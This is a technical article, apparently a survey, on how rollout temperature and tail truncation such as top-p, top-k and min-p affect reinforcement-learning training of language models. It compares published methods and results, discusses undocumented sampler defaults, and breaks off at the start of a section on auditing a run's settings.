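A fixed temperature loses its effect as the policy sharpens. Suppose a policy gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If training raises that probability to 0.99, the odds become 99 to 1, and restoring them to 9 to 1 takes a temperature of log 99 / log 9, or about 2.1. That temperature would also apply to every other position.

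The effect of hot rollouts on entropy also depends on the sign of the advantage. Wang and colleagues added 64 extra hot or cool rollouts to each batch of 4,096, and in separate runs kept only the correct extras or only the wrong ones. Hot correct rollouts raised entropy, while hot wrong rollouts made it fall faster than it did under ordinary GRPO. In the running example, a hot sampler draws C more often. Rewarding C spreads the distribution out, while penalizing it moves most of its probability to A, which may explain the result. Ordinary GRPO learns from both kinds of rollout, so the two effects work against each other.

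Wang and colleagues built their method, SCOPE-RL, on this asymmetry. It samples extra rollouts at a temperature between 0.8 and 1.2, higher when entropy is below a target and lower when it is above, and keeps only the correct ones. It averaged 54.84 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.60 for GRPO. When the team also kept the incorrect extra rollouts, the average was 51.56 and entropy collapsed. The method works only because the trainer treats high-temperature samples as if they were drawn at T = 1, a practice that a later section examines.

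More entropy wasn't always better. The average score was highest, at 54.84, with an entropy target of 0.50, compared with 53.00 at 0.25, 53.45 at 0.75 and 53.13 at 1.00. In a run that used only wrong extras, entropy climbed above 7 and the score was 49.71.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't change a model's weights. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) instead trains a collapsed model to reproduce its own temperature-scaled distribution. This flattens the policy's distribution at T = 1, and reinforcement learning can resume from there. The retrained models kept their reasoning accuracy.

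### Hot at the start, cool at the end

A single temperature spends as much randomness on the last digit of a sum as on the choice of method. Exploratory Annealed Decoding, the method that Yang and colleagues propose in *Let It Calm*, lowers the temperature as each response goes on:

T(t) = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

Here t is the token's position and d controls how fast the temperature falls. The small-model runs used T_max = 1.2 and T_min = 0.1, and kept the first few tokens at T = 1 to avoid disturbing stock phrases. By the formula, the temperature drops below 1 after about 0.18d tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 0.74d. Training starts with d = 25, and d increases by 5 at each step. At the start of training, sampling is therefore almost deterministic after about 19 tokens. By step 200, the temperature drops below 1 at about token 187 and reaches 0.1 at about token 760.

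Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. The annealed runs did better on Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Their lead shrank when every method used 16 rollouts per prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they raised the schedule's minimum temperature to 0.8 because very low temperatures could lead that model into plausible but wrong solutions.

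In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the annealing schedule barely beat a constant temperature of 1.2. Their method, IntroLLM, learns the temperature with a small added network. Before each token, the network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or picks a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The rewards that train the model also train this network. A third method, from *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), learns a single temperature for a whole response.

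| Temperature in training | 1.7B: average accuracy | 1.7B: Pass@8 | 4B: average accuracy | 4B: Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1.2 | 29.36 | 59.58 | 39.60 | 68.17 |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.41 | 59.71 | 39.66 | 68.79 |
| Learned, one per response | 28.28 | 59.38 | 38.83 | 69.21 |
| Learned, token by token | 30.47 | 61.79 | 40.91 | 73.50 |

The two tests of annealing used different models, training data and reinforcement-learning algorithms, and any of these could explain the smaller gain. The learned token-by-token temperature did best, although each method again kept its own temperature scheme during evaluation. The learned temperature was higher at words such as "assume" and "consider" and on harder problems, and lower during arithmetic. Letting the network pick a new temperature at every token worked less well, and on the 4-billion-parameter model it did worse than choosing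 one temperature per prompt.

Yang et al. and Zhou et al. both found that their temperature schedules preserved entropy better than fixed temperatures did. This doesn't contradict the SCOPE-RL result, which concerned a single temperature for all tokens.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* provides another kind of evidence that a fixed temperature is a compromise. After training at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, it computed the temperature that would have made each rollout most likely. These temperatures clustered around different values for rollouts with positive and negative advantages, and the fixed setting generally matched neither. A failed response may contain many unlikely tokens because it had already gone wrong, so this correlation doesn't show that a cooler sampler would have solved the problem.

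### Spreading temperatures across a group

A trainer who doesn't know the best temperature in advance can also give the rollouts in one group different temperatures. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) found that such groups performed almost as well as the best single temperature. Well-timed jumps in temperature during training also helped, and a slow linear rise was safer.

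If a first token is improbable enough, raising the temperature still leaves it unlikely to be sampled. Even at T = 2, the twentieth-ranked first token in Kim and No's data had a probability of only about 0.0018, so a group of 8 rollouts had a 1.4 percent chance of including it. Their method, REFT, instead picks 4 of the 20 most likely first tokens uniformly at random, starts 2 of the 8 rollouts with each, and samples the rest as usual.

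They compared it with several uses of temperature, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with 8 rollouts per prompt:

| Rollouts | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.53 | 95.38 | 98.64 |
| Temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 within each group | 85.06 | 95.45 | 98.33 |
| T = 1.2 at the most uncertain 40% of tokens | 85.67 | 95.68 | 97.95 |
| T = 2 at the first token only | 85.59 | 95.83 | 98.56 |
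| REFT | 86.28 | 96.13 | 99.39 |

All the temperature methods improved Pass@1, but none improved Pass@64, where a model gets credit for rare solutions. On the 1,319 test problems, ordinary GRPO and the method that samples the first token at a high temperature differ by only one problem at Pass@64, while REFT leads GRPO by ten. That lead is small, and the model had almost mastered this test, but REFT also raised average Pass@64 on harder benchmarks.

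### Setting the temperature and changing it

Because models differ, a short trial before training is more useful than any recommended number. An engineer can sample a few hundred training prompts at temperatures such as 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, using the run's truncation and length limit, and record how many responses succeed, how many hit the length limit and how varied they are. The Polaris developers advise starting at a temperature where accuracy has dropped slightly and diversity has grown a lot, below the range where accuracy collapses. According to HKUNLP's project page, Polaris sets its first temperature from the diversity among rollouts and adjusts it during training.

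Incoherent text is the clearest reason to lower T, and it can be detected without an answer key. La Rosa flagged a model as fragile if, between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose by at least 20 points, or the share ending in the requested answer format fell by at least 20 points. Those thresholds were meant for sorting models, and smaller changes warrant action during a training run. Some models write long answers at any temperature, so it helps to read a few cut-off responses. If they are coherent, the run may need a higher length limit instead of a lower T.

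The share of successful rollouts needs more careful reading. If each rollout succeeds with probability s, a group of 8 contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − s^8 − (1 − s)^8

With eight samples per group, the share of groups that give a learning signal is 8 percent when the success rate s is 0.99 and 57 percent when s is 0.9. Raising the temperature on an easy prompt can therefore produce many more such groups just by making some correct answers wrong, and the model then learns mainly to avoid the noise that the sampler added. On a hard prompt, where a higher temperature might lower s from 0.10 to 0.05, the share drops from 57 to 34 percent.

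The share of prompts with no successes is more informative. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, it fell from 41.1 to 39.8 percent over four passes through the data under GRPO, and from 42.3 to 31.8 percent under SCOPE-RL. The SCOPE-RL run was solving problems on which all its earlier attempts had failed. If policy entropy is falling, the share of prompts with no successes has stalled and the text is still clean, a modest increase in T is worth trying. If a trial at higher temperatures finds no successes on those prompts either, the model may lack the knowledge it needs, and raising T further will only add noise.

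Raising T immediately increases the entropy calculated from the tempered distribution, even though the policy hasn't changed, so the log should also include entropy at T = 1. Training reward normally drops when T goes up, as it did at first in Liu and colleagues' runs, so runs should be compared on validation scores measured with the same sampling settings. If top-p or min-p is applied after temperature, changing T also changes which tokens the sampler cuts, so lowering T late in training can remove a behavior that earlier rollouts contained.

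## Deciding whether to cut the tail of the distribution

Truncating rollouts helps mainly by producing cleaner text and making the optimizer more stable. Its main drawback is that it can exclude rare tokens that lead to responses worth learning from.

### Stray tokens become training targets

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, it also rewards irrelevant tokens in responses that reach the right answer. In its DeepSeek-V3.2 report, DeepSeek (2025) gives this as a reason to use top-p or top-k sampling during reinforcement learning. Truncation keeps extremely improbable tokens out of the rollouts, so training never reinforces them.

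A rare token also moves the policy further than a common one. In the running example, drawing C with an advantage of +1 raises C's logit by 0.97 and lowers A's by 0.90, in units of the step size. Drawing A with the same advantage raises A's logit by only 0.10. Across all five logits, the update for C is about 11 times as large as the update for A. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these large gradients hinder learning from high-probability tokens.

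A token that has no effect on the score is as likely to appear in a good rollout as in a bad one, so over many rollouts its rewards and penalties roughly cancel, leaving noise. A token that spoils responses appears more often in failures, so training makes it less likely. If the sampler cuts that token, training provides no direct evidence against it, and the finished model may still produce it when run without truncation. Large updates help a useful rare token become common quickly.

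### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek found that top-p helped keep the model's language consistent during training when the trainer applied the same list of kept tokens as the sampler. Top-p also helped keep reasoning in one language in another reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, according to its developers.

A plausible explanation is that a multilingual model gives a small probability to foreign words at many positions, and that one foreign word makes others more likely. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a switch to another language, 63 percent of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one switch. Top-p 0.95 prevents a switch wherever the tokens more likely than the foreign word already have a total probability of at least 0.95.

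DeepSeek gives no figures with this finding, and its training also rewarded language consistency directly, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from truncation. An engineer who wants untruncated rollouts could rely on a language-consistency reward alone. The model would then have to switch languages in some rollouts and lose reward before it learned to stop.

### Numerical disagreement in the tail

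Most runs generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so their probabilities differ slightly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that these differences do the most damage in the tail.

Their proof assumes that the two programs' values for any logit differ by at most a small amount, ε. A token's log-probability is its own logit minus the logarithm of a sum over all tokens. Raising the token's own logit slightly raises its log-probability by only 1 − p times as much, where p is the token's probability, because the token also contributes to the sum. Raising another token's logit lowers the log-probability in proportion to that other token's probability, and the other tokens' probabilities total 1 − p. The worst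 case is an error of ε in the token's own logit and an error of ε in the opposite direction in all the others. The log-probability is then off by at most

2ε(1 − p)

This limit is 0.02ε for a token with a probability of 0.99 and almost 2ε for one with a probability of 0.001. (Strictly, p is the token's probability at some point between the two programs' logits, but the distinction disappears as ε shrinks.)

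The paper also shows that the errors on rare tokens tend to have the same sign, so they add up over a long response. The sampler is more likely to draw a token when a rounding error has raised its probability, so the rare tokens that appear in rollouts tend to be more probable in the sampler than in the trainer.

The proof doesn't determine where to cut, because the limit hardly changes within the tail. It is 1.94ε for a token with a probability of 0.03 and 2ε for one with a probability of one in a million. The threshold was chosen by experiment. Both the sampler and the trainer apply min-p with m = e^(−13), which cuts tokens whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the top token's. All five tokens of the running example are well above this threshold.

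They also prove that pruning can change the expected reward by at most the maximum reward times the response length times the largest share of probability removed at any step. With a maximum reward of 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, this limit is below 1 only if the kept mass exceeds 0.99994 in every context. They expect the kept mass to be almost exactly 1 in nearly all contexts, but a single context with a heavier tail would make the guarantee useless. The method's training results are therefore a stronger argument for it than the guarantee.

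They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, using groups of 16 rollouts. Without any correction, the disagreement between the two programs grew rapidly and training collapsed. Capping the importance weights that correct for the disagreement left a persistent gap. With pruning, the disagreement stayed stable and the model kept learning. The best run scored 26.55 percent higher on AIME 2025 than the peak of the uncorrected run, but it combined pruning with a separate correction, masked importance sampling, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. The experiment offers little support for top-p 0.95, which can cut tokens more than 20,000 times as likely as any that this pruning removes.

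### Do correct solutions need the tail?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for a much tighter cut. Their method, RLPT, samples only from the 4 most probable tokens at each step and stores that list so the trainer can apply it too. To justify this, they measured how often the tokens of correct solutions rank near the top of a model's distribution. They used grade-school mathematics, programming problems and general instructions, starting with each dataset's reference solutions.

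| Model and task | Top 2 | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: math | 91.5% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 8B: code | 92.0% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| 8B: general | 83.0% | 91.0% | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| 32B: math | 92.1% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 32B: code | 92.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 32B: general | 83.8% | 91.7% | 95.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

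The models are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. From these figures, Pang and colleagues conclude that pruning "does not impose an upper bound on performance".

High coverage per token can still leave few solutions intact, because a solution survives only if every one of its tokens does. If misses were independent, 97.4 percent coverage per token would give a 100-token solution a 0.974^100 chance of surviving, or about 7 percent. The chance would be 0.8 percent with the top 4 tokens, the setting RLPT uses, and only 45 percent even with the top 32.

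The misses are probably not independent. Pang and colleagues found them mainly at the beginning of answers and among infrequent symbols, so more solutions survive pruning than this calculation suggests. A solution that doesn't survive may also have a close variant that does. The 7 percent figure therefore shows that high coverage per token doesn't guarantee that pruning is harmless, but it isn't an estimate of how many problems remain solvable.

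The paper considers the misses unimportant to the core reasoning. But an entry token can matter most at the beginning of an answer, and *Where Rollouts Begin* found, like Kim and No, that the probability of a first token is barely related to correctness. Keeping only the top 4 tokens may therefore remove openings that work just as well.

Pang and colleagues then did the same for correct solutions that the models had written themselves:

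| Model and task | Top 2 | Top 4 | Top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: math | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8B: code | 98.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 8B: general | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 32B: math | 92.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 32B: code | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 32B: general | 92.4% | 100% | 100% |

The paper presents this as evidence that the tail contributes almost nothing to correct reasoning, but it doesn't state the temperature or truncation used to sample these solutions, and the result depends on both. A sampler with top-k 8 would produce 100 percent coverage by construction, and top-p 0.95 or a low temperature would come close. Untruncated samples at T = 1 would be a fairer test, but even those would include few solutions that depend on a rare token, because the model seldom writes such solutions.

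The training comparison used Qwen3-8B and ran for 200 steps. DAPO is the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier. Datacom and Wireless are sets of telecommunications questions.

| Test | No training | GRPO | GRPO with RLPT | DAPO | DAPO with RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-17k | 25.2 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
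| Datacom | 55.65 | 50.87 | 51.30 | 54.43 | 54.78 |
| Wireless | 50.87 | 52.17 | 55.65 | 49.57 | 50.43 |
| Code | 40.89 | 40.18 | 40.92 | 39.87 | 39.01 |
| Average | 34.34 | 36.20 | 37.91 | 36.38 | 37.32 |

RLPT's average score was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's and 0.9 higher than DAPO's, but RLPT scored lower in 3 of the 12 comparisons. Its gains were most consistent on Math-17k. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gain over GRPO there equals one problem. On Math-17k, keeping 4 tokens worked better than keeping 8, 16 or 32, and at 32 the score fell back toward GRPO's.

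The RLPT paper explains the gains by proving that masking the tail reduces gradient variance, and RLPT's gradients were smaller and steadier. But lower variance isn't always an advantage. A sampler that always drew the same token at some position would produce no variance there, and the trainer would learn nothing about the alternatives.

The improvement may not come from truncating the rollouts at all. A revised abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* for ICML 2026 reports consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics across several random seeds. It attributes them to using the same token set in the sampler and the trainer, not to top-k rollouts alone. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the few tokens outside the top 32 could be necessary for complex reasoning.

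### Rare words that open a new line of reasoning

The strongest argument against cutting the tail is that doing so can remove words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has just reached a wrong answer. The model states that answer with probability 0.97, and with probability 0.03 it writes "Wait", reconsiders and gets the right answer. Top-p 0.95 would cut "Wait" because the other continuation alone exceeds 0.95.

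In the experiments, ordinary GRPO made such words less likely at positions where they were a real alternative. After training, the model wrote them mostly where they were almost certain to be sampled, with an average probability of 0.91. Entropy fell, and performance plateaued and then collapsed.

Lp-Reg adds a penalty to the training objective when a sampled token is among the least probable in the batch, has a negative advantage and is still at least 2 percent as likely as the top token. The penalty makes training less likely to push the probabilities of plausible rare tokens toward zero. On Qwen3-14B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 60.17 percent with Lp-Reg and 57.43 percent with GRPO. On Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the averages were 52.54 and 48.56 percent, and training with Lp-Reg stayed stable for 3,000 steps. Lp-Reg also raised Pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 57.85 to 64.95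 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The study also provides evidence that part of the tail is harmful. When Huang and colleagues removed the 2 percent threshold, so that the penalty protected even the least likely tokens, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. They also compared five exploratory words with five irrelevant ones, such as "cost" and "fine", at positions where each had a probability below 0.1. On average, the exploratory words were more than 1 percent as likely as the top token, and the irrelevant words were less than 1 percent as likely. Min-p 0.1 would cut both groups in most of these cases. The 1 percent boundary is a rough guide because the comparison covered only ten words and the two groups overlapped.

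However, Lp-Reg changes the training objective, not the sampler, so these experiments don't show that truncated rollouts cause training to stall. In contexts where the sampler cuts "wait", truncation would prevent training from directly penalizing or rewarding the word. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that such words often appear where the model is uncertain about the next token. Top-p keeps more candidates at those positions, so truncation rarely eliminates these words everywhere.

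### Training runs with and without truncation

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compared truncated and untruncated rollouts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it had originally solved in at most two of five attempts. All runs used T = 1 and groups of 8. One setting started with top-k sampling at k = 10, raised k to 20 after about 50 million generated tokens, and removed the limit after about 100 million. Because truncation can change response length, they compared the runs after 150 million generated tokens rather than after a fixed number of steps.

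| Rollouts | Validation accuracy (mean ± standard deviation of three runs) |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 18.34 ± 2.51 |
| Top-k 10 | 21.49 ± 2.58 |
| Top-k 20 | 23.35 ± 1.28 |
| Top-k 10, then 20, then no truncation | 23.29 ± 2.51 |

This is the best evidence for truncation. All three top-k 20 runs scored higher than all three untruncated runs. The scores are rough estimates, though, because they were interpolated between infrequently tested checkpoints, which were 106 million tokens apart for one untruncated run. Changing k also changed how heavily the trainer weighted each token, so exploration may not explain the whole difference. On a separate test set, with one run per setting, the untruncated model scored 23.07 percent, while top-k 10 and the widening schedule both scored 23.87 percent.

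Top-k 20 also cuts the distribution differently from top-p 0.95. It keeps all five tokens in the running example, including C. The result supports removing tokens ranked below twentieth, but provides little evidence on whether to remove a third-ranked token with a probability of 0.03.

The best cut may change during training. In a follow-up, runs that started with top-k 10 and removed truncation at 100 million tokens averaged 24.23 percent, compared with 22.97 percent for runs that kept top-k 10 throughout. The switch helped in only two of three pairs of runs, so this hypothesis needs more testing before it can support a recommendation. The hypothesis would fit with RLPT's good results in short runs.

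Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested top-p itself in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two grid puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the player must cross the ice without falling into a hole. They ran each setting five times, for 200 steps per run. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

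| Training rollouts | Sokoban: Pass@1 | Sokoban: Pass@128 | FrozenLake: Pass@1 | FrozenLake: Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| T = 0.5 | 45.6 ± 7.0 | 62.8 ± 10.7 | 58.7 ± 15.0 | 76.9 ± 12.1 |
| T = 0.7 | 40.2 ± 26.8 | 51.9 ± 33.6 | 63.7 ± 7.1 | 70.3 ± 4.9 |
| T = 1, no truncation | 46.5 ± 14.7 | 55.0 ± 11.3 | 63.7 ± 5.9 | 74.1 ± 7.2 |
| T = 1.3 | 53.6 ± 7.6 | 58.8 ± 10.6 | 60.9 ± 12.1 | 70.3 ± 12.0 |
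| T = 1.5 | 57.4 ± 11.6 | 64.4 ± 11.1 | 62.8 ± 6.8 | 68.4 ± 6.9 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 47.3 ± 2.8 | 55.9 ± 11.4 | 61.9 ± 8.0 | 72.5 ± 4.5 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 42.5 ± 12.7 | 46.6 ± 15.2 | 66.4 ± 6.2 | 74.1 ± 7.1 |
| T = 1, top-k 20 | 45.5 ± 9.3 | 55.3 ± 14.2 | 61.3 ± 7.3 | 75.6 ± 13.2 |
| Temperature set per prompt | 61.1 ± 8.6 | 69.7 ± 9.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 80.0 ± 8.3 |

Top-p 0.95 and no truncation differed by less than 2 points on every measure. But the difference in Pass@128 on Sokoban is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, so top-p could still have a sizable effect. The biggest drop under truncation, from 55.0 to 46.6 with top-p 0.9, could also be noise. These puzzles need only a few kinds of move, so they may be a poor test of behaviors that depend on a rare word.

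Ordinary reinforcement learning can make rare solutions disappear even when the sampler keeps the full vocabulary. On Sokoban, Pass@128 fell from 76.6 percent before training to 55.0 percent after training without truncation.

No fixed temperature was best on both puzzles. T = 1.5 had the highest averages of the five on Sokoban but the lowest Pass@128 on FrozenLake. Oh and colleagues' method, in the last row, keeps a running estimate of how often the model solves each prompt. It raises the temperature to as much as 1.5 for prompts the model usually fails and lowers it to as little as 0.67 for prompts it usually solves. This gave the highest average Pass@128 on both puzzles, although its intervals overlap most of the others. With the maximum limited to 1.2, Pass@128 still improved on FrozenLake, but on Sokoban it improved only with a maximum of at least 1.3. With GRPO, the method raised Pass@128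 from 55.3 to 72.5 on Sokoban and from 77.8 to 81.2 on FrozenLake.

### Comparing no cut, a very low cut and top-p 0.95

The three options differ greatly in how much they can remove. The last row of the table is for a run of 2.2 million rollouts, the size of the *Stale but Stable* run described earlier, assuming each rollout passes through a given position once.

| | No cut | Min-p at e^(−13) | Top-p 0.95 |
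|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept in the running example | A to E | A to E | A and B |
| Highest probability a cut token can have | No token is cut | About 2.3 in a million | 5 in 100 |
| Most draws of a single token that the cut could prevent | 0 | About 5 | About 110,000 |

Without a cut, every token can still be sampled, and the trainer needs no record of which tokens were kept. Leaving the tail in is a sensible default if the text stays coherent and the sampler and trainer assign nearly the same probabilities.

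The very low cut is worth trying if rare tokens are destabilizing training. It rules out almost no behavior that a run could realistically reach, because the run would hardly ever have drawn any particular token it removes. It won't do much about language switching, because a foreign word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 survives it. It also becomes weaker at higher temperatures. If the sampler applies temperature first, the threshold at T = 1.2 is equivalent to about 1.7 in 10 million at T = 1.

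Top-p 0.95 makes sense if consistent, readable text matters more than finding unusual behavior, and if the trainer can apply the sampler's list of kept tokens. Experiments so far don't show that it improves or harms final scores. It most clearly disadvantages behaviors that begin with a token of 1 to 5 percent probability, which an untruncated run would sample often.

Before training, an engineer can estimate how much useful training data truncation would remove. They can sample a few hundred rollouts without truncation, find positions where the sampler drew a token that top-p 0.95 would have cut, and generate several continuations from that token and several from the most likely alternative. If the continuations from the rare tokens are mostly garbled or score lower, truncation would remove little useful data. If they sometimes solve prompts that the continuations from the most likely tokens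 never solve, top-p 0.95 would remove data that the run needs.

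## Finding out which settings a training run used

Whether a run could have sampled token C depends on its temperature, its truncation rule and the value of p. Published reports often omit at least one of these. The settings an engineer wrote down can also differ from the ones the sampler applied.

### What published runs report

Some papers report their sampling settings in full. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* lists the temperature, top-p and top-k for its runs on Qwen3-8B-Base. Yang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base at a temperature of 0.95 for the *Stale but Stable* run, and deliberately turned off both top-p and top-k.

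They did so because their method relies on an identity that fails under truncation. Without truncation, the distance between two distributions, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability, equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over sampled tokens, where ρ is the importance ratio. With truncation, the average leaves out the cut tokens because they are never sampled. In the running example with top-p 0.95, the true distance between the sampler and the policy is 0.04, but A and B both have a ratio of 0.96, so the sampled tokens give only 0.02.

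Other reports omit some of the sampling settings. *EchoRL* (2026), which adds a training signal for prompts that the model already solves every time, lists a rollout temperature of 1.0 but no top-p or top-k. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* gives p as 0.97, but its list of reinforcement-learning hyperparameters has no temperature. DeepSeek's description of top-p sampling for V3.2 gives neither p nor the temperature. *Start Classifying* (2026), however, gives both temperature and top-p for a search agent trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

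In the table, "not stated" means the passage describing the run's sampling settings omits the item. The last column shows whether the trainer applied the sampler's list of kept tokens.

| Run | Rollout temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Same mask in the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | 1.0 | 0.95 | off | not stated |
| *Stale but Stable* | 0.95 | off | off | no mask to apply |
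| *Internalize the Temperature* | 1.0, or 1.2 after a collapse | off | not stated | not stated |
| *Start Classifying*, search agent | 1.0 | off | not stated | not stated |
| *EchoRL* | 1.0 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *MAI-Thinking-1* | not stated | 0.97 | not stated | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not stated | on, value not stated | not stated | yes |

A training run may have used a temperature other than 1 or top-p truncation even if the paper doesn't report either setting. The engineers may have accepted a default without checking it, or set the value in a script and not thought it worth reporting. The *EchoRL* runs used the training library verl with the inference engine vLLM, and either program could have supplied a value for top-p. Readers can find the missing settings in released code if it includes the launch script and the software versions.

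Knowing p without the temperature is often not enough to tell which tokens a sampler keeps. At T = 1, top-p 0.97 keeps C, because A and B add up to only 0.96. At T = 0.9, A and B add up to 0.973, so a sampler that applies temperature before top-p cuts C. The published settings for MAI-Thinking-1 therefore don't determine whether its sampler would have kept a token like C.

### Numbers that describe something else

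The sampling settings recommended to a model's users may differ from those used in training, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek-V3.2 recommends T = 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for local deployment, but the model's training rollouts may have used other values.

The word "rollout" can also mislead. In *Start Classifying*, a section on inference gives a "rollout temperature" of 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for mathematics, followed by the number of samples drawn for each benchmark, so these appear to be evaluation settings. For the search agent, the same section gives T = 1.0 for training and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, for evaluation.

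One paper may use many samplers, as the comparison by Oh and colleagues does, so a claim about a paper's sampler has to specify the run. The temperature can also change within a run. *Internalize the Temperature* used T = 1.0 for its ordinary runs but raised it to 1.2 when resuming from a collapsed checkpoint. *TGRL* (2026) uses two temperatures within each group of four responses to a prompt, one for a single response and another for the remaining three.

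### Evaluation can hide behavior that training samples

Evaluation samplers are often narrower than training samplers. The table shows how this affects token B, which the policy gives a probability of 0.06.

| Run | Evaluation sampler | Chance of B in training | Chance of B in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | T = 1, top-p 0.7 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| *EchoRL* | T = 0.6, no top-p cut | 0.060 if training didn't truncate | 0.011 |
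| *Start Classifying*, search agent | greedy | 0.060 if top-k was off | 0 |

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* used top-p 0.7 for validation to reduce the variance of its scores. This setting can remove a token with a probability as high as 0.3. Suppose a policy starts a response with one token 71 percent of the time and with another 29 percent of the time. About 29 percent of training rollouts sampled at top-p 0.95 would start with the second token, but no validation responses sampled at top-p 0.7 would.

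*TGRL* evaluates at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which would leave only A in the running example. These settings are reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a team that looks for unwanted habits only in validation samples could miss one that training is reinforcing. Reading some of the training rollouts avoids this problem.

### How a sampler ends up with settings nobody chose

The launch script passes sampling settings to the training library, which builds a request for the inference engine. If the request leaves out a setting, the engine uses its own default or a value from a configuration file distributed with the model.

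Suppose an engineer sets T = 1 and leaves top-p blank, intending to sample without truncation, but the model's configuration file lists a recommended top-p of 0.95 for chat. If the engine uses that value, the sampler cuts C throughout the run.

Widely used software can apply sampling settings that the user never specified. In its 2025 releases, vLLM's server took missing sampling values from a model's generation_config.json file unless the operator disabled this. Hugging Face's Transformers library long used a top-k of 50 when neither the caller nor the model's file set one. Newer releases may behave differently, and training libraries such as verl, TRL, OpenRLHF and slime may have different defaults. These can be checked in the documentation and source code for the installed version.

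The safest practice is to set every value explicitly, including the ones that turn a rule off. Setting top-p to 1 turns it off. The value that turns off top-k depends on the software, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* and *Stale but Stable* both used −1.

Engines also differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. An engineer can test an engine's order by finding a context with probabilities like those in the running example and drawing 1,000 single tokens from it at T = 1.2 with top-p 0.95. C should appear about 50 times if the engine applies temperature first, and never if it truncates first.

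### Limits outside the sampler

A record of temperature and truncation omits other settings, such as the length limit, that also determine which samples reach the optimizer. Microsoft AI initially capped rollouts at about 8,000 tokens and doubled the cap in stages to about 128,000. In the first stage, no rollout could include a behavior that starts after 10,000 tokens, whatever the value of p. The search agent in *Start Classifying* was limited to six conversation turns, so it could not show any behavior that needed a seventh.

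Another setting to look for is the rule for choosing which prompts to train on. Microsoft AI typically sampled 16 responses to a prompt and continued only if between 5 and 80 percent of them earned a positive reward. It then completed a group of 128 responses and kept the group only if that share was between 10 and 80 percent, so a group needed at least 13 successes.

Suppose a model can solve a prompt only with an unusual method, which it uses in 1 rollout out of 100. In 128 rollouts, the method would appear 1.28 times on average. The chance of reaching the 13 successes needed to keep the prompt is about one in a billion, so this rule would almost certainly discard it. Training would then not reinforce the method, even if the sampler had produced it.

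The rule excludes the method only on prompts where it is the only way to succeed, which is also where it would gain the largest advantage. On a prompt that the model solves half the time by ordinary means, the group would usually pass the filter, and a rollout that succeeded with the unusual method would be rewarded like any other success. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* disabled this kind of group filtering in its main experiments.

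### Checking the sampler against its own output

Anyone with access to a run can test the settings with a short audit:

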